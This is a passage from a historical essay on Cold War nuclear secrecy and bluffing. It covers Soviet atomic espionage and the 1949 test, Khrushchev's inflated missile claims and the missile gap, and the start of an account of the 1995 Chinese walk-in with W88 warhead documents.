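Kurchatov could use the intelligence he had read to steer his colleagues, but he could not tell them how he knew. He gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Other physicists assumed that a second Soviet team was working on the same problems and supplying the answers. Many of the physicists took Western talk of atomic spies for propaganda. They learned the truth only in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Gordin describes their reaction as tremendous shock.

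This secrecy protected the spies and helped Beria check their information. He worried that the Americans might have planted false data, and a physicist's result was better confirmation if the physicist had not seen the intelligence. Beria set up parallel laboratories for this purpose and kept a group of German scientists working separately as a back-up. He also had little trust in his own scientists. When Anatoly Alexandrov, a senior scientist, showed him some plutonium and said it was warm, Beria replied that Alexandrov could have heated it.

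This checking took time. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the first Soviet test, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Sharing the stolen material more widely might have saved more time, but thousands of people could then have revealed the theft. As it was, a defector from an ordinary Soviet laboratory would probably have told the Americans, sincerely, that the bomb was Soviet work. The Tu-4 programme neither had nor needed this protection. Suppliers across the country knew they were copying American parts, because Tupolev rejected any part that did not match the original.

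### Molotov's claim

The Soviet government was hinting that it had the bomb almost two years before its first test. On 6 November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, mocked Americans who put their faith in the secret of the atomic bomb, saying that "this secret has long ceased to be a secret". Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, but by then Beria had been forced to tell Stalin that the project would miss its deadlines.

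Molotov's words were narrowly true, because spies had given Soviet leaders the main secrets of the American design in 1945. But his words naturally implied that the Soviet Union could now build a bomb, or had built one, which was false. The bluff was convenient because Molotov could let foreigners draw that conclusion without stating it himself.

His colleagues did not consistently support him. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that two weeks earlier Andrey Zhdanov, Stalin's second-in-command, had called the American monopoly "temporary", conceding that it still existed. Andrey Vyshinsky, another senior diplomat, later called the monopoly an "illusion".

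Holloway's account of Soviet policy explains why Molotov might have done this. Stalin wanted a bomb as quickly as possible, and until he had one, he wanted to stop the Americans from gaining any diplomatic advantage from theirs. He therefore tried never to appear intimidated. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

There is little sign that Molotov's claim changed American estimates. In July 1948, eight months after the speech, the head of the CIA told President Harry Truman that a Soviet bomb was remotely possible by mid-1950 but most likely in mid-1953. The agency had better information than Molotov's speech. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, available on Atomic Archive, reports that "the highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The Americans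 were right to dismiss the boast, but the date they predicted was still far too late.

### The American forecasts

Predictions of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. Gordin's essay and talk give these examples:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, Nobel Prize-winning scientist | Autumn 1945 | Two and a half years, so 1948 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years, so 1951 |
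| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, so 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years, so 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Groves gave two other forecasts that autumn, one of about ten years and one of five to 20 years. He knew more about building atomic bombs than almost anyone, but people with access to more secret information tended to make longer, less accurate forecasts.

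The forecasters differed partly over how hard a bomb was to build. Groves, an engineer, thought the hard part was the factories. The physicists thought it was the physics, and that the physics wasn't very hard. They also knew the best Soviet physicists from before the war and respected them, whereas many American officers and diplomats thought the Russians were fools.

Groves had another reason that he could not give in public. He had secretly bought control of 97% of the world's known uranium. The Soviets were indeed short of uranium, and in August 1945 they did not know where they would get enough. But geologists had hardly looked for it before the war, and it turned out to be fairly common. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the part of Germany they occupied.

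Nobody on the American side knew when the Soviets had started, so even a correct guess that they would need five years to build a bomb could produce the wrong date. People who said five years in 1945 often said it again in 1947 and 1949. They also meant different things by "having the bomb." Some might have meant a first test, and others a stockpile or a weapon that could reach the United States.

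None of these forecasts explicitly accounted for espionage. Gordin thinks that Groves, who knew the most about the leaks, did not consider them at all. The Americans were therefore judging the Soviet programme by what they thought Soviet science and industry could do alone.

The theft explains only part of the error. The test took place almost four years before the CIA's most likely date. If espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, as Burr estimates, it explains between a quarter and a half of the gap. Gordin attributes much of the rest to Stalin, who could take labour and materials from a devastated civilian economy without facing unrest. Groves had correctly identified the obstacles but had not expected a government to remove them so ruthlessly.

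The CIA also failed to use some of its intelligence. Its agents learned details about a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany that made distilled calcium, which the Soviets needed to produce uranium metal, but the office that wrote the estimates did not take this into account. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes that office as cut off from almost the entire defence and foreign policy establishment. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* connects the failure with the agency's knowledge of a Soviet project using heavy water, one of two materials that can keep a plutonium-producing reactor running. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first bomb used the other, graphite. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets tested their bomb, the office produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet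 bomb.

### The test and the air sample

The Soviets exploded their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at a site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. They had built bridges and tunnels there and tied up animals at various distances to measure the effects. Beria had brought a physicist, Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who had watched an American test in 1946 as an official Soviet observer. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove over to ask him whether it had looked the same, apparently because he still worried that his scientists might be fooling him.

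Moscow announced nothing. On 3 September an American B-29 modified for weather reconnaissance flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. This was the 112th alert from the American detection system, and all the earlier ones had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

Six days later, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter gave Truman a memo about "abnormal" radioactivity over the North Pacific. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* recounts that he was unsure of the cause but listed an atomic explosion in Asia as his first hypothesis. The Americans sent up more flights and warned the British, who collected samples north of Scotland. The US Navy found further traces in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. By 19 September the scientists had concluded that the dust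 came from a plutonium bomb with a layer of uranium around its core, and that the bomb had exploded in the last days of August.

The United States had decided to build a detection system only in 1947, and the first, provisional version began operating routinely in the spring of 1949. If Kurchatov had kept to his original schedule, the Americans might well have missed the test.

Truman still had to decide whether to tell anyone. A State Department official's record in the National Security Archive shows that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign minister, advised against an announcement at that time. One argument was that Americans had already had about as much bad news as they could stand. But Truman reasoned that the United States would look hopelessly unaware if Moscow announced the news first. Two officials close to Truman told reporters that he had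 waited until the Senate finished debating military aid to Europe, according to *Russia and the Atomic Bomb*, a press report from that week in Papers Past.

On 23 September, in the *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), Truman said only that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." He did not call it a bomb, give its date or hint at how he knew. The detection system was also a secret capability, and he disclosed its result while hiding how it worked, but Soviet spies in the British embassy in Washington found out.

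### The TASS reply

Moscow answered on 25 September through TASS, the official Soviet news agency. TASS said that the Soviet Union was doing a lot of blasting "with the latest technical means" to build hydroelectric stations, mines, canals and roads, and that people abroad might have noticed some of it. It did not confirm that there had been a test. It then reminded readers of Molotov's speech and said that American scientists had been wrong to take it for a bluff, because the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947.

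The two halves of the statement are hard to reconcile. In the passage on blasting, the Soviet Union was concealing a real test by offering an innocent explanation for the explosion, while in the passage on Molotov it was bluffing about a bomb it had not had in 1947.

The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held*, published two days later, compared the Russian and English texts, which also differed. In the English version, Molotov's statement had meant that the Soviet Union "had this weapon at its disposal", which dates the bomb itself to 1947. The press agency translated the Russian as saying that the Soviet Union had already discovered the secret and "has this weapon in its possession". A reader could take this to mean that the Soviet Union had the secret in 1947 and the weapon now, which would have been true.

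The difference may be due more to grammar than to cunning. Russian normally keeps the original tense when it reports what someone said or meant, so "has" in the Russian text can also refer to 1947. If so, the English translator was following English rules. But the Russian could be read as true and the English could not, so foreign readers got the bolder claim.

They mostly didn't believe it. Officials in Washington pointed out that the Soviets were unlikely to have had a bomb without testing one, and said that American instruments would have detected an earlier explosion. The first argument was sound, but the second was itself an overstatement, since the detection system had been running routinely for only a few months. The story also became harder to believe when the press quoted a senior Soviet official in Berlin as saying that Soviet atomic experiments had reached a decisive stage in January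 1949.

The CIA survey *Foreign Radio Reactions to the President's Statement About an Atomic Explosion* found that Moscow had read out the TASS statement in more than 40 broadcasts without further comment. Stations outside the Soviet sphere agreed almost unanimously that the Soviets now had the bomb, and the few that discussed the claim about 1947 rejected it. The suggestion about blasting could not have done much to hide the bomb because, as British experts observed, anyone who could use atomic energy to dig canals could also make an atomic bomb.

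Few people had believed the Soviet government when it claimed a bomb it did not have. Once it had one, Truman's word was enough to convince almost everyone. He was much more credible than Molotov because an American president had no obvious reason to invent a Soviet success.

The announcement did not include the number of bombs the Soviets had, and this time observers overestimated their arsenal. In early October 1949 US Air Force intelligence judged that Tu-4s could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return, or reach targets further east on one-way missions. It was right about the bomber, which Moscow had displayed, but the Soviets had just used their only bomb in a test. Even at the end of 1951 they had at most a handful that an aircraft could carry, and they did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

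Observers also had to explain how the Soviets had done it so quickly. Foreign radio commentators gave most of the credit to captured German scientists. At a closed congressional hearing on 17 October, Senator Edwin Johnson doubted that the Soviets could have "stumble[d] on to the very best way to do this job" without some help. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was very good. Johnson's suspicion was reasonable, but his only evidence was the speed and the method, and both were compatible with Hillenkoetter's explanation. The matter became clearer in early 1950, when Fuchs confessed to the British.

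### Why Moscow kept quiet

Soviet leaders expected the test to stay secret. According to Burr, they did not know that the United States could detect one, and Truman's announcement probably stunned them. They therefore had to improvise the TASS reply, which makes it weaker evidence of their original intentions than the silence before it.

Schweber and colleagues report that Gordin argues in his book that the Soviets never planned to announce their success. Giving an enemy such information went against the habits of Stalin's state, and the Russians were baffled that the Americans seemed to prefer openness. Beria's treatment of his own physicists shows how strong those habits were. Khariton's role as chief designer stayed secret for decades.

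Habit can't be the whole explanation, though. Stalin's government was evidently willing to advertise its weapons when this seemed useful, since it flew the Tu-4 at a public air show and let Molotov hint at an atomic bomb before one existed. Permanent silence would also have given up the bomb's value as a deterrent. The evidence for any definite plan is thin. Ethan Pollock, a historian of the Soviet Union who contributed to the same symposium, points out that Russian archives have yielded little on how Stalin and Beria made strategic decisions.

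The Soviets had also built only one bomb, which they destroyed in the test. A government that declares itself a nuclear power invites its enemies to ask how many weapons it has, and on 30 August 1949 the Soviets had none. That was a good reason to delay an announcement, but not to delay it forever. A lack of bombs also didn't always make Stalin cautious. By Gordin's account, he had none left when he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. By then, however, Truman's announcement of the Soviet test had led the Americans to believe that he had some.

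Other explanations depend on what Stalin feared the Americans would do. Gordin suggests in his essay that the Soviets first claimed a bomb to deter an American attack, then hid their real one to avoid provoking an attack before they had a stockpile. Burr, citing Holloway's book, gives a milder explanation, that the Soviets didn't want to give Washington a reason to speed up its own nuclear programme.

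The fear of attack fits poorly with Holloway's argument elsewhere that Stalin did not think war was close in the late 1940s. The Americans were demobilising and tired of fighting, and Stalin expected the next great war in 20 or 30 years. Gordin's version is also logically weak, because if fear of an attack can explain both claiming a bomb and hiding one, it could explain almost anything Moscow did.

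The fear of an American build-up is more plausible, and a build-up did follow. In January 1950 Truman ordered an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and in April an official report, NSC 68, called for massive military spending, partly in response to the Soviet test. This doesn't prove that Stalin had foreseen it. Gordin also thinks the test mainly gave a new argument to Americans who already wanted these policies. But if so, silence would at least have denied them that argument for a while.

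The small stockpile may also explain why Moscow both bluffed and concealed. An announcement in August 1949 would have told the Americans when Soviet production had begun to yield weapons, and they could have worked out that there were very few. A vague claim to have had the bomb since 1947 gave them no such date, and anyone who believed it would have had to allow for two extra years of production. Burr says the Soviets did try to create the impression of having had the bomb since 1947. No document shows that they reasoned this way about numbers, but it would explain the TASS statement's odd mix of bluff and concealment better than secrecy or fear alone.

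The theft gave the Soviets another reason for silence. Fuchs had passed on secrets until 1948, and other spies were still at work in 1949. News of an early Soviet bomb was bound to make the Americans look harder for leaks, as Senator Johnson's question shows. Showing the Tu-4 had posed no such risk, because Washington already knew where the original bombers had gone and the Soviets did not need any more of them. Neither Gordin nor Holloway explains the silence as a way to protect spies, so this is an inference from the circumstances.

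Moscow did not officially confirm that it had the bomb until 1951. The Soviets carried out their second test on 24 September that year. In a statement preserved by the Truman Library, the White House announced on 3 October that another atomic explosion had taken place and dismissed Soviet "pretensions" that their programme was purely peaceful. Stalin acknowledged the weapon in a reply printed in *Pravda* a few days later. He said that American hostility had compelled the Soviet Union to have it, and that Americans were upset because they no longer had the secret to themselves.

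The Soviet Union now had a few usable bombs, so the timing fits a government that was waiting for a stockpile. It fits Gordin's view equally well, because Stalin was again answering an American announcement and might otherwise have said nothing. On 18 October, less than two weeks after his reply, a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a Soviet test for the first time.

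## Khrushchev's missile claims, 1957 to 1962

Even when the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic bombs, it had no good way to drop them on the United States, because its Tu-4 bomber lacked the range for a return trip to most American targets. Soviet designers developed long-range jet bombers and an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to the United States, but for years the Soviets had very few of either.

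Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s until 1964, spent several years persuading the world that he had plenty of missiles. He had to hide how few he had, but the missile programme's origins in captured German rockets and engineers were no great secret.

### The 1955 flypast

On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow counted the new M-4 Bison bombers as they flew past. Ten came over, then nine, then another nine, according to Fred Kaplan's account, reprinted in the CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird). *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka 1982) gives the total as 29. Later estimates suggest that the Soviets had only ten in service.

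If that is right, some of the bombers must have flown past more than once. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American estimates, says that the same ten aircraft apparently flew past repeatedly in different formations, and that they were probably the only Bisons built by then. Kaplan is more cautious, saying that some analysts suggested this years later but nobody ever confirmed it.

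It is also unclear whether Soviet leaders wanted to create a lasting false impression. Mihalka points out that they said little about their bombers before or after the flypast. When General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, visited in 1956, they flew only three Bisons and four Tu-95 Bears, a larger propeller-driven type, and took him to an outdated engine factory. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, told the visitors that "we do not want to boast about our offensive weapons". Mihalka concludes that the Soviets were trying to lower American estimates. Either the flypast had never been part of a wider plan, or the plan had changed.

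The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) judged that Soviet deception was unlikely to have inflated the American estimate of about 40 Bisons and 40 Bears. It reports that competent observers saw at least 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956. The Soviets had also passed up easy ways to push the estimate higher, and had let the Americans see evidence that lowered it. This is a good argument against a sustained deception campaign, but it doesn't rule out a trick on one afternoon in July 1955, because a fleet of ten Bisons then could have grown to 22 by the following April.

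Even if the flypast was a trick, it explains only part of the American error. In January 1957 the intelligence agencies predicted 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. According to Kaplan, the flypast seemed to confirm such forecasts but was not their basis. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and interpreted the evidence to fit that number.

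CIA economists found the mistake by studying the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 0 to 4 but none ending in 5 to 9, which suggested that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten, as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. The two sides were still arguing when the Soviets tested an ICBM and American attention moved to missiles.

### The claims and the missiles

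On 26 August 1957 TASS truthfully announced a successful ICBM test. On 4 October the Soviets used a version of the same rocket, which the West called the SS-6, to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Anyone with a radio receiver could pick up its signal, so nobody could dismiss Soviet rocketry as propaganda.

But the SS-6 was a poor weapon. Its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each launch site needed enormous support facilities. The Soviets decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better missile, but Khrushchev's claims continued to grow. The wording below comes mostly from Mihalka.

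| Date | Claim | ICBMs deployed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1957 | The Soviet Union has tested a missile that can reach any part of the world | None |
| After Sputnik, late 1957 | "We now have all the rockets we need" | None |
| November 1958 | ICBM production has begun | None |
| February 1959 | The Soviet Union has "organized the serial production" of ICBMs | None |
| Mid-1959 | "We have enough rockets for America, too" | None |
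| November 1959 | The stockpile could wipe out "all of our probable opponents" | None |
| January 1960 | There are "already enough" weapons and rockets to destroy any attacker | The first goes on duty |
| September 1960 | The Soviet Union is "superior" in ICBMs | Two to four |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that the first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960 and that only two were in place by the end of the year. A CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint counts four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. Both counts are far below what Khrushchev implied.

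*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) treats the claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain. It is also the source of most of Mihalka's quotations. The claims depended on a real achievement, since Sputnik had already proved that Khrushchev's rocket worked. He could claim first a tested missile, then one in production, then a stockpile. Each claim followed plausibly from the last, but observers could verify only the first. Molotov had no comparable achievement to point to when he hinted at an atomic bomb in 1947.

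Khrushchev also avoided giving numbers. He is supposed to have said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When the head of the CIA, Allen Dulles, suggested that the Soviets had few ICBMs, a Soviet commentary replied, "How many rockets do we have? Enough!" American analysts could have tested a specific figure, but "enough" could mean almost anything. It was arguably true if a few missiles were enough to deter an attack.

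Some later writers have defended the claims, saying that Khrushchev was describing a growing missile force that included many shorter-range missiles. Mihalka objects that Khrushchev kept referring specifically to intercontinental rockets. Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled asking his father why he exaggerated. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" and that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. This is a son's recollection, but it is the most direct evidence that Khrushchev knew he was exaggerating.

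### Why observers could not check

Secrecy was as important to Khrushchev's bluff as Sputnik was. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s the CIA had no well-placed agent in the missile programme. In a 1957 study of deception, the CIA admitted that estimates of Soviet missiles rested largely on analogy with American experience. It thought deception had hardly affected these estimates, but only because there was so little evidence to distort.

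The Soviet government also offered a reason for the lack of evidence. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, Zhukov's successor as defence minister, said that missiles did not need large airfields and that his forces could easily conceal their launch sites. Observers who believed him could conclude very little from failing to find missiles.

American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956. They found the ICBM test site at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, but never covered most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. President Dwight Eisenhower also stopped the flights for 16 months, partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. Photographs of a few areas could not expose the bluff, because that required showing that missiles were absent from a huge country.

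The Soviets apparently did not build dummy missiles for the U-2s to photograph, so their bluff could last only until someone photographed the rest of the country. Mihalka finds the absence of dummies odd, since Soviet military writers recommended using them and the claims grew slowly enough to leave time to build them. He suggests that Soviet leaders did not appreciate how good the cameras were, or that the claims never reached the people who would have staged the evidence.

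### What the Americans believed

The first big American estimate came before the biggest Soviet claims. In November 1957 the intelligence agencies said the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts had taken their old forecast of 500 bombers and replaced "bombers" with "missiles". Khrushchev did not claim to be producing ICBMs until a year later, so his production claims can't have caused the estimate, though they probably helped to sustain it.

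The clearest sign of Khrushchev's influence is from 1959. After his February speech, CIA analysts asked the agency's propaganda specialists to study Moscow's statements about rockets. The resulting paper, in June, accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

Other evidence suggested a slower programme. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the official forecasts fell. But the panel still assumed that a country testing the SS-6 would deploy it widely. The table shows how wrong the agencies' forecasts were as a result. The figures are for missiles on launchers and come from the CIA history in Bird and Bird.

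| Estimate | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' joint estimate, February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Agencies' joint estimate, June 1961 | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | – | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Army and Navy, June 1961 | – | "A few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
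| Agencies' joint estimate, September 1961 | – | 10–25 (in September) | – | – |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. The Army and Navy estimates were much more accurate, but not necessarily because their analysts were better. Each service's estimate also suited its budget, since the larger the Soviet missile force, the stronger the argument for giving the Air Force more money.

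By early 1960 some officials had good reasons for doubt. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by a National Security Agency analyst, describes a working group that reviewed the Air Force's evidence that spring and concluded that the test site at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. One CIA analyst also estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to overlook. The Air Force replied that the Americans were looking in the wrong places. Nobody could disprove this without looking everywhere, and in August 1960 the CIA's best guess was still 400 missiles by mid-1963.

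### Eisenhower's secret

Observers also have to decide what to reveal, and Eisenhower's government kept its best evidence secret. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that the latest estimate described what the Soviets would probably build, while earlier ones had described what they could build. Several senators suspected that the administration had changed the basis of the estimate to make the gap disappear. Dulles then defended the estimate for hours in a closed hearing, but when a senator pressed him on Soviet test failures, he would say only that the sources were highly sensitive.

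Secrecy protected the U-2 and the other American sources. The Soviets already knew about the flights, since they had complained about them, but they may not have known how much the cameras could capture. Secrecy also kept the administration from showing the public why it doubted Khrushchev. In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy claimed that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

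The U-2 photographs that Eisenhower kept secret gave reason to doubt Khrushchev's claims. Publishing them might have weakened the bluff but would not have ended it. Mihalka writes that the administration knew from the U-2 that the Soviets had not deployed the SS-6 in large numbers, but Bird and Bird say the photographs never settled that question. Their account is probably closer to the truth, because the US government's secret estimate in February 1960 still predicted up to 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961.

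### How the bluff failed

In August 1960 Corona, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first usable film. That mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The images were less sharp than the U-2's, but they improved, and by the summer of 1961 they covered enough ground to show that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites.

The CIA also had a source inside the Soviet military, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky. In the spring of 1961 he reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the ICBM force hardly existed. He warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy was working towards it. The US intelligence agencies lowered their estimate only partly in June 1961, and waited for more photographs before cutting it to between 10 and 25 launchers on 21 September. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop,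 who had done much to publicise the missile gap, printed the gist of the new estimate in the *Washington Post*.

Khrushchev may have hoped to make his claims true before anyone could check them. His engineers were developing a more practical missile, the SS-7. In October 1960 one exploded at Tyuratam before its first flight. The accident killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces and many others, and stopped launches there for three months. Even without the accident, the Soviets could hardly have built hundreds of launchers by the summer of 1961.

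Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defense secretary, told reporters early in 1961 that the missile gap did not exist. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH that this embarrassed the White House, which had just won an election on the issue. By the autumn the administration had better evidence that there was no gap and a stronger reason to say so publicly. Khrushchev was threatening Western access to Berlin, and the Americans wanted him to know that they did not believe he had the advantage.

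Gilpatric made the case on 21 October 1961 in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. He said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. Even after a Soviet surprise attack, he said, the country could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could by striking first. According to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman*, he added that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value.

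Gilpatric disclosed only part of what the Americans knew. In the extracts, he gave American numbers but no count of Soviet missiles, and he did not mention satellites. He let Khrushchev know that the Americans had seen through the bluff but not how, much as Truman had announced the first Soviet atomic test without saying how the Americans had detected it.

The speech was aimed at the European allies as well as Moscow. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said that it was meant to persuade the allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Kennedy read the speech in advance, and the secretary of state made changes. Gilpatric then flew to Europe, where he found that the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

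Malinovsky accused the Americans of preparing a surprise attack, but the Soviets soon lowered their claims. Khrushchev had claimed superiority in missiles in 1960. In January 1962 Malinovsky said that Kennedy had once admitted the two sides were equal, and called this "more or less correct". In May Khrushchev insisted that Soviet strength was "not illusory". He agreed that Kennedy had called the two sides' forces equal, but said the Soviets were really stronger because peace-loving people everywhere were on their side.

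### What the bluff achieved

Khrushchev's missile claims brought no obvious lasting gain. Soviet leaders may have expected one because of the Suez crisis of November 1956, when the prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at a missile attack on Britain. The Soviets had no missile in service that could reach it. According to the NSA memoir, a British intelligence officer later said that two of the four squadrons he knew of in the Mediterranean flew home because of the threat. This is only an anecdote, and Britain had other reasons to stop fighting. In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the West a six-month deadline over Berlin, but the Western allies held firm and he let it pass.

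The bluff did help to provoke an American build-up, which continued after its exposure and included a decision to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

Germany had got more out of a similar bluff in the 1930s. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how German governments secretly built up an air force after the First World War, then exaggerated its strength once Hitler announced it in 1935. The Germans repainted transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays alongside fighters that had no suitable weapons yet. They gave the American aviator Charles Lindbergh a tour of their factories, and he told Allied officials that it would be foolhardy to fight Germany. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, took this assessment to the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Nobody can say how much the exaggeration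 contributed, since Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war. But Hitler was at least pressing his demands while his rivals still believed him, and he was rearming fast enough to make some of the exaggeration true. However, Mihalka notes that inflated figures in the British press also increased pressure on Britain to rearm, so the Germans began to suggest that they were only keeping pace.

### Did exposure lead to Cuba?

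In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Mihalka argues that the failed bluff was one cause. Khrushchev's foreign policy had relied on a reputation for nuclear strength, which the Americans had just destroyed. He had few ICBMs, but his shorter-range missiles could hit the United States from Cuba. Putting them there was the quickest way to replace the threat he had lost.

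The timing fits, because the missiles arrived less than a year after Gilpatric's speech, and so does the choice of weapon. But Mihalka acknowledges that he had little direct evidence of Soviet strategic aims and had to infer them from what the Soviets said and did. He also goes too far in saying that the Soviets apparently had no satisfactory ICBM in production. The CIA's figures show 4 launchers in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 a year later. Khrushchev could have waited, though he would still have been well behind the Americans.

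Khrushchev said he sent the missiles to protect Cuba from an American invasion, a reasonable fear since the United States had sponsored a failed one in April 1961. That fear explains why he wanted to help Cuba, but it explains less well why he chose missiles that could destroy American cities. He could have had both motives.

The effect of exposure is also hard to separate from the effect of the weakness it exposed. Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, and the American build-up would have worried him even if Gilpatric had said nothing. But while the Americans believed his claims, he had less need to back them quickly with real missiles. Exposure therefore probably made the Cuban plan more attractive, though the evidence doesn't show that he would otherwise have rejected it.

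The Soviets tried to hide their missile deployment in Cuba until the missiles were ready. Khrushchev privately assured Kennedy that no missile able to reach the United States would go there. On 11 September 1962, three days after the first shipload arrived, TASS said Soviet rockets were so powerful that the USSR had no need to look for launch sites abroad. Moscow was now using its old exaggeration of its missile strength to help hide the deployment, but Kennedy's government already knew how few of those rockets the Soviets had. In October a U-2 photographed the Cuban sites, which the Soviets had not camouflaged.

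## China and the American W88 warhead design, 1995 to 1999

In 1995 a Chinese man approached CIA officers and offered them documents that contained evidence of a theft of American nuclear secrets. Intelligence officers call such a volunteer a *walk-in*. One of the documents contained information about the W88, the most advanced American nuclear warhead, which Trident submarines carry on their missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him. If so, China revealed its own theft to the United States, and nobody outside China has established why.

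### What the walk-in brought

Some American officials already suspected a theft. In 1992 China had begun a series of nuclear tests, apparently to develop smaller, lighter warheads for missiles carried by road vehicles or submarines. Its existing warheads were roughly as advanced as American designs of the 1950s, so this looked like a jump in capability. But the tests would have looked much the same if Chinese scientists had made the progress on their own.

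The walk-in's documents seemed to settle the matter. A House of Representatives committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox investigated in 1998 and published a declassified report in May 1999. The report said the walk-in had handed over an official Chinese document, marked "Secret", with design information on the W88 and technical information on five other American warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report for Congress last updated in 2006, dates the document to 1988, so China had the information about seven years before the CIA learned of it.

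*China Spy Probe Shifts to Missiles* (Pincus and Loeb, 2000) reports that he brought 13,000 pages in all, only 76 of which dealt with nuclear warheads. He had sent the collection out of China through DHL. A former official who had read much of it thought it was a five-year plan for China's next generation of missiles.

NDTV's *China's Spies Are Catching Up* (2011) reports the man's claim that he went into an archive after hours, stuffed hundreds of documents into a duffel bag and threw it out of a second-storey window to avoid the guards. He said the bag broke and he had to gather up the papers outside. In this account, he approached the CIA in Southeast Asia. An online encyclopedia article, *Cox Report*, says he went to the American Institute in Taiwan, which does the work of an embassy there. According to Cox, he offered material to Taiwan as well as to the CIA.

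People who read the nuclear pages disagreed about how much they revealed. The Cox committee wrote of "specific design information" on the W88. The US intelligence agencies, which published their own findings in April 1999, a month before the committee's report, said China had obtained "at least basic design information" on several American weapons, including the W88, but they did not know whether it had any blueprints (Arms Control Association, *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*). A group of Los Alamos scientists who re-examined the documents concluded that the pages were specifications for companies that make re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on their way down, and that the supposed secrets were "fairly basic". All three descriptions could be accurate, since a fact can be classified and still be of little help to a warhead designer.

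### Why the CIA suspected a plant

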